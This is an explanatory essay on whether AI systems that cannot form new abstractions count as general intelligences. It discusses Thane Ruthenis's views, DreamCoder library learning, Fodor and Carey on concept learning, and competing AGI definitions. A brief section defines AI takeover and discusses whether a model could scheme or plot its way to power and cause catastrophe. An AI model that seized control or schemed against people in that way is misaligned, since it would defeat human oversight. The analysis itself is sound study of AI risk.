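# Whether AI systems that cannot form new abstractions are general intelligences, and what risk they would pose

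## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI whose intelligence is general in the way that human intelligence is, but researchers disagree about what that generality consists of. On one view, it is the capacity to form new abstractions and reason with them. An abstraction is a concept that stands for many particulars, or for a structure of simpler concepts, and that a thinker can treat as one unit. For example, "strategy" stands for a long sequence of chess moves, and "market" for a mass of traders. An abstraction is new for an AI system if the system did not have it at the end of training but later forms it, keeps it and reuses it in its reasoning.

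Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a competent graduate essay on almost any subject. Doing so would be good evidence that a student had general intelligence, but on this view it is no evidence that a model does if the model wrote the essay by selecting and combining concepts it acquired in training.

Others consider the same systems general. In January 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) posted a passage on his blog declaring that "generality has been achieved". It contrasts language models with earlier landmarks such as AlphaGo, which played Go, and AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of proteins, each trained for a particular purpose. The passage uses "general" to describe the range of tasks a system can do, whereas the rival view uses it to describe what a system can do when its existing concepts are not enough.

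### Ruthenis's position

The choice of definition matters more if it bears on how dangerous a system is, as Thane Ruthenis (2023) argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. Ruthenis writes about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and he published the essay on the forum LessWrong. He holds that a system either has generality or lacks it, and that language models lack it. He writes that they have "a wealth of crystallized intelligence, but zero fluid intelligence", meaning a great deal of stored knowledge and skill but no ability to go beyond it. In his account, their abstractions form a fixed set, built in training, that only more training can extend. The set covers nearly every abstraction people have come up with, so it is very hard to find a problem for which a model has no ready-made method.

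He also holds that goals are inseparable from general intelligence, because every step of general reasoning is a step towards some outcome. That rules out an AI that is superhuman at mathematics but unable to scheme, a compromise many researchers have hoped for. In his view, inventing a new field of mathematics takes the same machinery as inventing a deception, and a system without that machinery is not much use to mathematics. He said this belief explains why he agrees with pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, but that he did not speak for them.

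By December 2023 he had concluded that developers could make language models a thousand times larger and the models still wouldn't acquire goals, end the world or invent whole new fields of science, as long as the training method stayed the same. He thinks the same limit restricts both their ability and their danger, so a design change that lifted it would increase both. He worried that a researcher would make such a change, go on thinking of the result as just another language model, and never check it for hidden plans.

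His clearest account of essays and engineering projects came that same month, when a critic asked what result would change his mind. He described a project in which someone asks an AI to write analytical software, and partway through the AI runs into an unsolved mathematical problem. The AI recognises the problem and works out how to approach it, rather than making up an answer or borrowing the nearest known formula. It splits off smaller problems where necessary and develops a theory in which new concepts build on other new concepts, all tailored to the software. The finished program works about as well as a human programmer's would.

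AI systems would have to do this regularly, not just once, to satisfy him. They would have to do it in most fields and with little tailoring by people, about as easily as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could write a graduate-level essay. He uses the essay as an example of what is already easy, not as evidence of generality. An engineering project would be evidence only if the engineer had to invent concepts along the way rather than just assemble known parts.

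The critic replied that very few people could pass such a test without help. The objection is fair because Ruthenis grants general intelligence to nearly every human. Passing would be strong evidence that an AI forms new abstractions, but failing would be weak evidence that it cannot, since most people would fail too.

### How a language model is trained and used

Much of the argument depends on the fact that a language model normally stops learning, in one sense, before anyone uses it.

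A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text (a word or part of a word). Numbers called weights, many billions of them in the larger models, determine what the function computes. Training sets these weights. In the first stage, a program feeds the model passages from an enormous body of writing, compares each prediction with the piece of text that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more probable. This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which turns the text predictor into an assistant.

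The corrections stop once the model is in use. To answer a question, the model runs only the forward calculation from text to probabilities, which does not change the weights. Developers keep the weights fixed for practical reasons. Many users share one set of weights. Corrections require some signal of the right answer, which ordinary conversation seldom provides. A model whose weights changed daily would also need new safety tests after each change. Developers change the weights only when they retrain the model and release a new version.

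The context, which is the text the model takes in as it works, does change. It includes the user's request, any accompanying documents and whatever the model has written so far, including notes to itself. If a user describes an invented card game in the context, the model can play it even though the game appears nowhere in its training. The model loses the rules when the conversation ends, unless another program saves them as text and adds them to the context next time.

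An AI system could therefore hold an abstraction in its weights or in its context. In the comments on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis compared the context to human working memory and thought the context already had more room. He thought language models lack lasting adaptation, and that a context would have to span roughly a human lifetime to make up for it, which would take too much compute. A commenter expected add-on memories to solve this. Ruthenis answered that stored facts matter less than new instincts, meaning changes in how the system thinks by default.

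Reinforcement learning is another way of setting the weights. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an output is correct, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics. The model can thereby learn methods that no human has written down, so its abstractions need not all be ones that humans already have. However, these abstractions still enter the weights during training and are fixed afterwards, like everything else in the weights.

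The method depends on a verifier. A computer can check a formal proof in moments, but no program can reliably judge whether a political strategy is wise or a theory illuminating. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a running thread of short entries, Ruthenis argued in 2026 that reinforcement learning of this kind works only where success is easy to check, and that the resulting skills do not carry over to other domains. The first claim is close to a description of the method, but the second is empirical, and much of his case depends on it.

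### Crystallized and fluid intelligence

Ruthenis takes the distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence from human psychology and applies it to language models. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary, arithmetic and standard chess openings. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. According to a commenter on *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, existing tests of fluid intelligence require a person to find patterns and relations among unfamiliar objects, infer the rules behind them and apply those rules. The commenter wrote that people with more fluid intelligence notice the pattern sooner and waste fewer steps.

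Ruthenis's own example is tic-tac-toe. Suppose you had lost all memory of the game, and someone gave you the rules and an hour to think before you played a few rounds against a machine that moves at random. He expects you would win comfortably. He thinks the important step would come before any practice games you might play in your head, when you looked over the rules and saw at once that the centre square is a good one to take. You would have worked out a useful principle from the structure of the game, with no experience of playing it.

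Psychologists treat fluid intelligence as a matter of degree. Ruthenis agrees that people differ in how much mental capacity they can put behind general reasoning, but he thinks a system either has it or doesn't. His claim that language models have "zero" fluid intelligence, where a psychologist might say "low", depends on this all-or-nothing view.

The two kinds of intelligence also strengthen each other. *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that applies the same distinction to AI, describes a loop in which a system has new ideas, or acts and observes the results, and adds what it learns to its crystallized knowledge, which it can then use to form better ideas. People do this throughout their lives, but a language model with fixed weights can do it only through its context or with the help of whoever trains the next version.

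### Misuse, accident and takeover

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Whether an AI system could cause one is a separate question from whether anyone intended it to.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a terrorist asks a model for help with a pathogen. An accident is harm that nobody intended, even something as small as a coding program deleting the wrong files. In a takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over humanity against human wishes. A takeover that no person planned is the most extreme kind of accident. If a dictator uses AI to seize and keep power, that is misuse, even though the AI did most of the work.

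Ruthenis said in December 2023 that the dangers of language models were those of misuse, but he considered them serious. He named total surveillance so cheap that any tyrant could afford it, and malicious people releasing half-autonomous programs to wreck economies or politics. He added in discussion that he was somewhat worried about a permanent dystopia built with such tools. Such a dystopia would be an existential catastrophe by the definition above. He ruled out a training run that accidentally produces something that plots its own way to power and kills everyone.

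### The four premises

A fixed-repertoire system can select, fill in and combine the abstractions it acquired in training, but cannot form new ones. According to the claim, such a system is a tool, not a general intelligence, and poses an existential danger only if people misuse it. The claim rests on four premises.

1. General intelligence requires the capacity to form new abstractions.
2. A system without that capacity can still be widely competent.
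3. Such a system is a tool, without goals of its own.
4. An existential catastrophe that nobody intends requires an AI that forms new abstractions.

The conclusion about risk depends mostly on premise 4. If it is true, a fixed-repertoire system cannot cause an existential catastrophe by accident, whatever it is called and whether or not it has goals. Premise 3 adds some separate support, since a system with no goals of its own has no motive to seize control, but such a system can still do great damage by malfunctioning. Premise 1 mainly affects whether these systems count as "general", so a reader could reject its definition of AGI and accept the rest of the argument.

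Premise 2 keeps the claim from being trivial, because a system that can do almost nothing is obviously harmless. But it also makes premise 4 harder to defend, because the more a system can do with a fixed set of abstractions, the harder it is to show that it couldn't cause a catastrophe.

Ruthenis's 2023 argument does not establish premise 3 by itself. Even if every general intelligence pursues goals, systems that are not general intelligences may do so too. The chess program Stockfish, for example, steers towards checkmate without forming any new concepts. Ruthenis therefore needs a further claim about language models in particular. In December 2023 he claimed that they respond to situations with something like trained reflexes, though abstract and elaborate ones, and do not search for actions that would bring about an outcome in the world. On premise 4, someone who appears to be Ruthenis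 conceded in a 2026 reply that it is not obvious whether killing off humanity would take "true creativity".

All four premises could be true without applying to today's AI systems. Whether current models can form new abstractions is a separate, empirical question. In 2023 Ruthenis put the chance that GPT-4 had fluid intelligence at under 2 percent, but he admitted that outward behaviour could not settle the question. Success at a new game is weak evidence if the game resembles ones the model has already seen. Founding a new science on request would be much stronger evidence, but he thought only an AI already able to defeat humanity could do it.

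Ruthenis's answer has stayed much the same, although AI systems have changed a great deal. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he expected none of the known ways of improving AI to be enough for AGI. In 2026, he thought current methods could achieve superhuman hacking and superhuman, if "workmanlike", mathematics, but he still saw no sign of new concepts in the models' output.

Some of Ruthenis's readers doubted the verdict from the start. One predicted in 2023 that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in language models, and that it would grow gradually. Another argued that what a model learns from its context already corresponds fairly well to fluid intelligence, and cited papers reporting that language models develop general learning procedures to do this. Ruthenis replied that the papers probably do not show what they seem to, and that even if they did, this would be the wrong type of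 general learning.

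## What counts as forming a new abstraction

Ruthenis and his critics agree that a language model can learn something from its context and use it immediately, but they disagree about whether this ever counts as forming a concept. The question is hard partly because several achievements look alike to an observer, even though some are much harder than others.

### From a made-up word to a new concept

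Five achievements are worth separating.

1. Giving a value to an unfamiliar name. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis sets the made-up word "vulpnftj" equal to −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj. A language model answers 2, although it is very unlikely that anyone used the word as a variable in its training data.
2. Combining known concepts. A user asks a model to ponder the meaning of life as Genghis Khan, and it joins what it has stored about him to what it has stored about thirteenth-century philosophy.
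3. Defining a concept that shortens later reasoning. A student notices that some whole numbers above 1 have no divisors except 1 and themselves, and she calls them prime. Everything she later says about such numbers becomes shorter.
4. Keeping the concept for later problems. A month later she meets a question about fractions and thinks of primes at once, without working the idea out again.
5. Building further concepts on it. She defines twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, and reasons about them without going back to division.

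Ruthenis explains the vulpnftj answer by supposing that the model contains something like a list of variables, with one slot for a name and one for a value. The model fills both slots and does the sum, so it has learned something, but only in a way that training prepared. He thinks everything a language model does works like this, with slots at higher and higher levels. He imagines a module for arithmetic equations above the one for variables, then one for equations of any kind, then one for all mathematical reasoning, each with settings that adapt it to the problem. Other trees of modules handle philosophy or physics, and the Genghis Khan request draws on several of them. In his view, a model can combine the modules in an enormous number of ways, but gradient descent built all the modules.

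Under the claim, a system forms a new abstraction when it defines a new concept, not when it only combines existing ones. A definition that the system uses once and then drops would not count.

Many people would put the line elsewhere, because the definition of a prime combines ideas the student already had, namely whole numbers, division and having no other divisors. She seems only to have put them together and attached a label. Ruthenis also blurs the line by conceding that filling slots generalises. For example, a model that can imitate a thousand authors can probably imitate a style that a user has just invented. He accepts that in the limit this would reach full general intelligence, perhaps because the world contains only so many different kinds of problem. But he objects that it may be an extremely inefficient way to get there, and computer scientists have a way of measuring that inefficiency.

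### Library learning

Program synthesis is the branch of computer science in which software writes programs to meet a specification, often a few examples of what the program should do. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, described a system that does this and also extends the language it writes in. The system keeps a library of named functions. It adds a function when doing so reduces this total:

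length of the library + length of all the solutions written with it

The first term penalises names that do little work, and the second rewards names that shorten many solutions.

DreamCoder begins with a small set of basic operations and typically 100 to 200 tasks. A task might consist of several lists of numbers, each paired with its sorted version. A solution is a program that turns every input into the right output.

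Each cycle starts with a search. The system generates candidate programs, beginning with those a neural network rates most probable, and tests them on the examples. It stores up to five successful programs for each task.

Next, it looks for parts that the solutions share. Two programs can do the same thing in different code, so the system first rewrites each solution into many equivalent forms. In one case, one program doubled every number in a list and another subtracted one from every number. Rewriting them exposed a shared operation, which programmers call "map", that applies a given function to every item in a list. There were about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rewritings, and a compact way of storing them let the system search them in minutes. The system adds the most useful shared part to the library under a name, recalculates the total, and repeats the process until no addition lowers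 it.

In the last step of the cycle, the neural network learns to predict which library functions a task calls for. Half of its training data comes from tasks the system has solved, and half from new problems that the system creates by assembling random programs from its library. The improved network then guides the next search, which also draws on the expanded library.

Naming a pattern saves symbols overall if the pattern recurs often enough. Suppose a five-symbol pattern occurs 20 times across the solutions. Writing it out each time takes 100 symbols. Adding a name for it to the library takes 6 symbols (the name and the five symbols it stands for), and each use then takes 1, for a total of 26. In general, a pattern of *k* symbols that occurs *n* times takes *nk* symbols written out and *k* + 1 + *n* once named. Naming a five-symbol pattern therefore saves symbols if it occurs at least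 twice, while a two-symbol pattern must occur at least four times.

The saving in search is much larger. With 50 primitives (operations that the language does not define in terms of others), a solution of 12 symbols is one of 50<sup>12</sup> candidates, or about 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. If the solution contains the five-symbol pattern twice, naming the pattern shortens it to 4 symbols and adds one entry to the library, so the solution is one of 51<sup>4</sup> candidates, or about 6.8 million. A computer that checks a million candidates a second would need almost eight million years for the longer search and seven seconds for the shorter one. Real systems skip ill-formed programs, which makes both numbers smaller, but the number of candidates still grows exponentially with length.

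Naming a new function can also make solutions harder to find. Ellis and colleagues estimate the difficulty of search as roughly breadth raised to the power of depth, where depth is the program's length and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each point. A new function reduces depth but increases breadth. In the example, a 12-symbol solution that does not contain the pattern becomes 27 percent harder to find. A system that named every pattern it came across would therefore get worse at solving problems.

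Useful patterns also tend to have gaps. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives three small programs that contain the expressions 3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + *x*) and 3 + *x* × (2 + 1). These share the pattern "3 plus one thing times another". The paper's tool, Stitch, multiplies a pattern's size by its number of uses and looks for the highest result. This selects for patterns specific enough to save many symbols and general enough to apply often. Stitch starts from a partial pattern such as "3 plus something" and fills in the gaps. Filling a gap never increases the number of places where the pattern fits, so Stitch can discard a partial pattern as soon as its best possible saving falls below one already found. It built libraries about as good as those from DreamCoder's method, and did so between a thousand and ten thousand times faster. Forming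 good abstractions is thus also a search problem, and a better algorithm can make it far faster.

DreamCoder made all of the last three achievements when it learned to work with lists. The system defined a function that filters a list and kept it for later cycles. It used the filter to define a function that finds the largest element, used that to define one that finds the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists by finding the largest element, the second largest and so on. The sorting program takes five function calls, compared with 32 when written in the original operations. Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find the longer version. Given 60 physical laws and mathematical identities to learn, the system first worked out parts of vector algebra and then a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation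 and Coulomb's law of electric force. It learned 93 percent of them in eight cycles.

The full DreamCoder system solved more of the unseen problems than versions that stored whole solutions for reuse without extracting shared parts, so memory alone doesn't explain these results. However, people had chosen the tasks and the starting operations, and the physics problems came from revision sheets for school and medical-entrance exams. DreamCoder found concepts that were new to it in domains where experts already knew that good concepts existed.

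### Fodor's puzzle and Carey's reply

Every function in DreamCoder's library is a combination of the operations the system started with, so someone could still object that it never acquired a new concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar objection about people and took it much further. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) distinguishes three versions of his argument.

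The 1975 version starts from the premise that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. Suppose an experimenter shows you coloured shapes, tells you which ones are "daxes", and leaves you to work out that a dax is anything small or red. You can test that hypothesis only if you can already think "small or red", so the experiment teaches you which of your existing concepts the word stands for. If the concept is instead a primitive, one that you cannot express in terms of anything else you have, you cannot state the right hypothesis, so you cannot test it. Either way, learning adds nothing to what you can express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with the programming language Python, where no program you write enables the language to express something it could not express before.

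In 1981 Fodor added the empirical claim that philosophers and linguists had long tried to define ordinary words in simpler terms and had nearly always failed, except with words designed to have a definition, such as "prime number". He inferred that most concepts we have single words for, even "carburetor", are primitive and therefore unlearned, though he admitted that he was not convinced himself. By 2008 he had dropped the empirical claim and argued that nobody can learn even an obviously complex concept, such as "green or triangular", because the learner must already be able to think it to test it.

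If Fodor is right, his argument applies to gradient descent as much as to human learning, because a neural network's design determines in advance which settings of the weights are possible, and training only selects among them. By this standard, GPT-4 acquired no concepts in training, and people acquire none in childhood. Anyone who uses the standard to argue that AI systems cannot form new abstractions therefore gives up the contrast with human intelligence.

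The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the conclusion. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), she accepts that children start with innate concepts, including some for objects, agents and approximate quantities. But she argues that development also produces systems of concepts more powerful than those they grew from. She explains this by a process she calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Her best-known example is counting.

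A child first learns to recite "one, two, three, four" as a list of placeholders, words with almost no meaning. The child can learn that "three" comes after "two" before knowing what any of the words stands for. Separately, the child can keep track of very small sets of objects. According to *How to grow a self*, an article that summarises Carey's theory, children usually begin to understand "one" between 24 and 30 months of age, then match the next few words with small sets. They then draw an analogy between moving one word along the list and adding one object to a set. Once they apply that rule to the whole list, they have concepts for numbers far larger than any set they could keep track of before.

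Rule and Piantadosi also report a reply to Carey from the philosopher Georges Rey. He says that the children must have had the underlying ability to express these numbers all along, or they could not have drawn the analogy. In his view, Carey has explained how children become better able to use concepts in practice, but the range of meanings they could express in principle has not grown.

Rey's answer protects Fodor's conclusion by making it much less interesting. If "having" a concept means only that some possible course of learning leads to it, everybody has every concept at birth, and Carey could agree without changing her theory. People usually care about how anyone gets from a concept that is possible in principle to one they can use.

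Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, gives a different reply to the circularity problem. Many models of learning generate hypotheses at random. A learner who guesses the right one has entertained it once but doesn't thereby gain a reliable ability to think of it again. Testing and keeping that hypothesis can therefore add the missing ability. This reply works only for minds that rely on chance in this way, whereas considerations of resource use apply to any mind with limited resources.

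### What a fixed repertoire limits

Rule and Piantadosi argue that the human mind can carry out any computation, a property called Turing-universality or Turing-completeness. Given unlimited memory and time, such a mind could build any concept from very simple parts, so they think people have no expressive power left to gain in theory. Ruthenis uses the same property as an analogy for a sharp threshold of generality.

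Nobody has unlimited memory and time. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't directly form a concept that takes six. If it first forms two groups of three symbols and names each group, it can combine the two names to think the six-symbol thought. Forming the groups expands what this mind can express, though it wouldn't expand what a mind without the limit could express. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* offers a similar account of how people with small working memories reach complex ideas, in which they reuse earlier concepts as parts instead of rediscovering them each time.

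A fixed set of concepts therefore mainly limits what a system can find with a feasible amount of search. If its basic concepts are rich enough and it has room for long combinations of them, the system can express what a system with better concepts can. But it will fail to find many of those combinations, because they are long and there are too many alternatives. If a combination doesn't fit in its working space, the system can't express it at all.

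How tight the limit is depends on what else the system can do. Good guesses can make up for a missing abstraction. If training lets the system narrow 50 options to 5 at each point, the number of candidates for the 12-symbol solution without the new name falls from 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> to about 244 million. This matters a great deal for language models, because they are trained to guess what comes next. Good guesses and more computing power let a system solve longer problems, but the limit returns as length increases. At 30 symbols, five options at each point again give more than 10<sup>20</sup> candidates.

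This supports part of Ruthenis's position. Naming a useful new concept instead of recombining old ones can make the difference between solving a problem in seconds and in millions of years. But this doesn't support a fixed limit on what a system can do without new concepts, because any such limit depends on the available computing power, the quality of the guesses and the length of the problem.

### Combination, exploration and transformation

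The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew a related distinction between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity means putting familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways, as in a poetic image. Exploratory creativity means finding unnoticed possibilities within an established style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity means changing the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that the old rules excluded. One of her examples is the move from traditional Western harmony to music without a home key.

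A system with a fixed repertoire can clearly do both combination and exploration. Exploration can surprise even experts, because a simple set of rules may have consequences nobody has worked out. A surprising result is therefore weak evidence that a system has formed a new abstraction.

DreamCoder's library is harder to classify. Naming a function that finds the *n*th largest element doesn't change the set of possible programs, which suggests exploration. But it lets the system find programs it would never have found otherwise, which is much of what people value in transformation. Boden's categories concern which ideas a set of rules allows, not how hard those ideas are to reach. Her boundary between exploration and transformation also depends on how you describe the space. If you treat the possible sets of rules as one larger space, a change of rules becomes a step within it, much as Fodor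 treats learning as a choice among concepts that were available from the start.

Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The student who works out the concept of a prime has formed a new abstraction, although mathematicians have had it for more than two thousand years. A language model can't show the same ability with primes, because its training already covered them. Its training also covered nearly every other abstraction people have written about, so a concept that is new to the model will often have to be new to everyone. People who expect models to form concepts that are new in history, but expect humans only to form concepts that are new to themselves, are applying two different standards.

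### Concepts in context and concepts in weights

Suppose a model is checking a company's accounts. It finds the same problem in many places and writes in its notes: "Call a payment orphaned if it matches no invoice and its sender's account has closed." It uses the term for the rest of the job. Later, still with the same weights, it defines a "dead ledger" as one in which most payments are orphaned, and looks for those.

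On the library-learning account, the model has formed a concept if the definition shortens its later work. Ruthenis's picture suggests that it might not have, because training might already have built a module that applies any term given its definition, just as a simpler module uses any name given its value. The model would then be handling "orphaned payment" the same way it handles "vulpnftj", but with a definition in place of a value.

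That would be a fair description if the user had supplied the definition, but here the model chose it from a vast number of possible definitions, most of them useless. To choose well, it needs some procedure for detecting recurring patterns and deciding which ones are worth naming. Training may have fixed that procedure, but a fixed procedure can still produce new abstractions. DreamCoder's method for extending its library is fixed code, and the library still grows. Alan Turing answered a similar worry in 1950. As Rule and Piantadosi recount, he pointed out that a learning machine can follow permanent rules of operation while changing other rules that are valid only for a time.

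The concept outlasts the conversation only if the system includes a program that saves the notes, so whether the model keeps it depends on what counts as part of the system. Being stored in notes should not disqualify the concept. Mathematicians rely on written definitions, and Carey thinks that bootstrapping requires external symbols such as words or mathematical notation.

A system can still possess a concept more or less fully. Rule and Piantadosi propose measuring this as the total information in the concept minus the information the learner must get from elsewhere to use it. They illustrate this with word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which they estimate contains about 587,000 bits. An ordinary word processor possesses almost none of the book, since the user has to type all of it. A program with one unlabelled button for each of the 19 chapters possesses nearly all of it,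 since the user supplies only the order of the chapters, which takes about 57 bits.

By this measure, a model has a concept in its weights if a brief cue is enough to call it up. If the concept is in its notes, the model must read the whole definition each time. In the earlier count of symbols, naming a five-symbol pattern saved enough by the second use to make up for the definition. But a model that reloads its notes every session has to read the definition again each time, so if it uses the concept only once per session, writing the pattern out would take fewer symbols. The measure again depends on whether we count the notes as part of the system, because very little of the information comes from outside the model and its notes together.

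DreamCoder is the nearest experimental parallel because it stores knowledge in two forms. Its library contains explicit definitions, similar to notes in a context. Its trained neural network stores knowledge of when to use them, much as a language model stores knowledge in its weights. Ellis and colleagues tested versions without the network and versions that could not add to the library. On unseen drawing and block-tower problems, the full system solved close to 100 percent, while no alternative solved more than 60 percent. The network improved results whether the library was shallow or had many layers of concepts built on one another.

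This gives some support to Ruthenis's view that new instincts matter more than stored facts. A written definition can shorten a solution, but the system also has to identify when to use it, which becomes harder as definitions accumulate. The parallel is limited because DreamCoder's network was trained only in that domain, while a language model has broad experience using many kinds of definitions. A language model can also add worked examples to its notes, which give some guidance about when a concept applies.

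When a model defines a concept in its context, saves it and reuses it, the system made up of the model and its notes therefore counts as having formed and kept that concept. Retraining would make the concept easier to call up and apply, but the concept can exist without retraining. Ruthenis's statement that only more training can extend a model's abstractions is true of the weights. To show that it is also true of a model working with saved notes, he would need tests of actual models showing that such systems fail to find useful definitions or fail to build on the ones they have.

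## Whether general intelligence requires new abstractions

A system that defines useful concepts, saves them and builds on them would satisfy premise 1. Other definitions of general intelligence might exclude it and include a system with a fixed repertoire. Most published definitions do not mention abstractions, so anyone who relies on premise 1 needs a reason to prefer its definition to the others.

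### Performance in every environment

The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, animals and machines. They picture an agent exchanging signals with an environment. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how good the agent's situation is. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this format. The intelligence of an agent π is then

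Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves that environment's weight.

The sum covers infinitely many environments, so some have to count for less than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. A different weighting would change how agents rank.

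The weights have a large effect. Suppose one environment takes 5 bits to describe and another takes 15. Collecting every reward in the second adds 1/32,768 to an agent's score. Collecting only a tenth of the reward in the first adds 1/320, about a hundred times as much. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, therefore scores very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. They remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

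The formula sets no conditions on how an agent works inside. Formally, an agent is a fixed rule that takes the whole history of the interaction and returns a probability for each action. A language model with frozen weights also applies a fixed rule to the text in its context, so frozen weights do not rule out a high score. A context too short to hold the history would be a more serious handicap.

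The definition does not strictly require new abstractions, which raise an agent's score only through the rewards they help it collect. The weights add up to at most 1, so some finite list of environments carries all but a millionth of the total. An agent that started out with the best overall strategy for that list would score within a millionth of the maximum without ever forming a new abstraction. Nobody could build such an agent, because the list would be far too long.

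AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure, does not need new abstractions. It considers every computable environment from the start, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with events so far, and takes the action with the best expected future reward. No computer can run it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that even the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. New abstractions matter to every agent that can be built, because none can search through every possibility.

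### Learning efficiency and breadth

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows at the outset. Generalisation difficulty reflects how far a task departs from what the system has practised. Without his weightings, the score for a task is roughly

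generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

By Chollet's measure, a program that learns a new card game in 20 practice games is far more intelligent than one that needs ten million to play equally well. His definition does not specify how a system must learn, but systems that can form new abstractions have a strong advantage under it, because a well-chosen concept is one of the few ways to learn a task unlike any familiar one from a handful of examples.

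In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed classifying AI systems by what they can do, not how they do it. Their scheme rates performance and breadth separately. An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or slightly better, a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system is general rather than narrow if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI. The scheme would require new abstractions only if learning new skills does, and a system may be able to learn a skill from clear instructions without forming any.

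### Human abilities and economic value

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth 10 percent each, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The abilities are literacy, mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored 57 percent.

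On-the-spot reasoning, this scheme's version of fluid intelligence, covers problems that a person cannot solve with learned habits alone. GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 7. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and reasoning about what other people believe. It got half marks for discovering the rule behind a pattern, and none for a card-sorting task in which the only clue to the rule is whether each answer was right. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage.

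Read literally, this definition requires something close to new abstractions, since a system that scores 100 percent must infer unfamiliar rules and retain new information. But the tests check these abilities separately, so a system could pass both by inferring a rule in one puzzle and memorising an unrelated procedure that a user taught it, without retaining any concept it formed itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that breadth in this definition means coverage of different domains and does not include transfer to new conditions.

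*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a system can score high while completely lacking an ability. A system that could not solve any novel problem could still reach 90 percent. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, and says current models use long contexts and retrieval to "fake persistence".

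Hendrycks and colleagues also regard long contexts as a workaround for missing memory. They object that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention and do not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated material. They suggest that a proper memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. Their objections to long contexts are about efficiency and reliability, so a good enough system of notes could in principle answer them.

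Economic definitions of general intelligence are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A fixed-repertoire system could meet this definition without contributing an idea to any science if most paid work consists of applying known methods, but not if ordinary jobs regularly involve problems like the one in Ruthenis's software project. OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also make billions.

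### The case for requiring new abstractions

A definition of general intelligence that ignores new abstractions may leave out something important. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that any agent able to cope with the world at large would need to form them. An agent is part of the world it has to understand, so it can never hold a complete model of that world and has to rely on summaries. Such summaries can work because large collections of parts often follow simple rules of their own. A ball behaves differently from the particles that make it up, and the rules of storytelling have little to do with the rules of grammar. But an agent can't tell from one level what kinds of object it will find at the next, whether in chemistry or in geopolitics, so to be ready for anything it must be able to model kinds of object it has never met.

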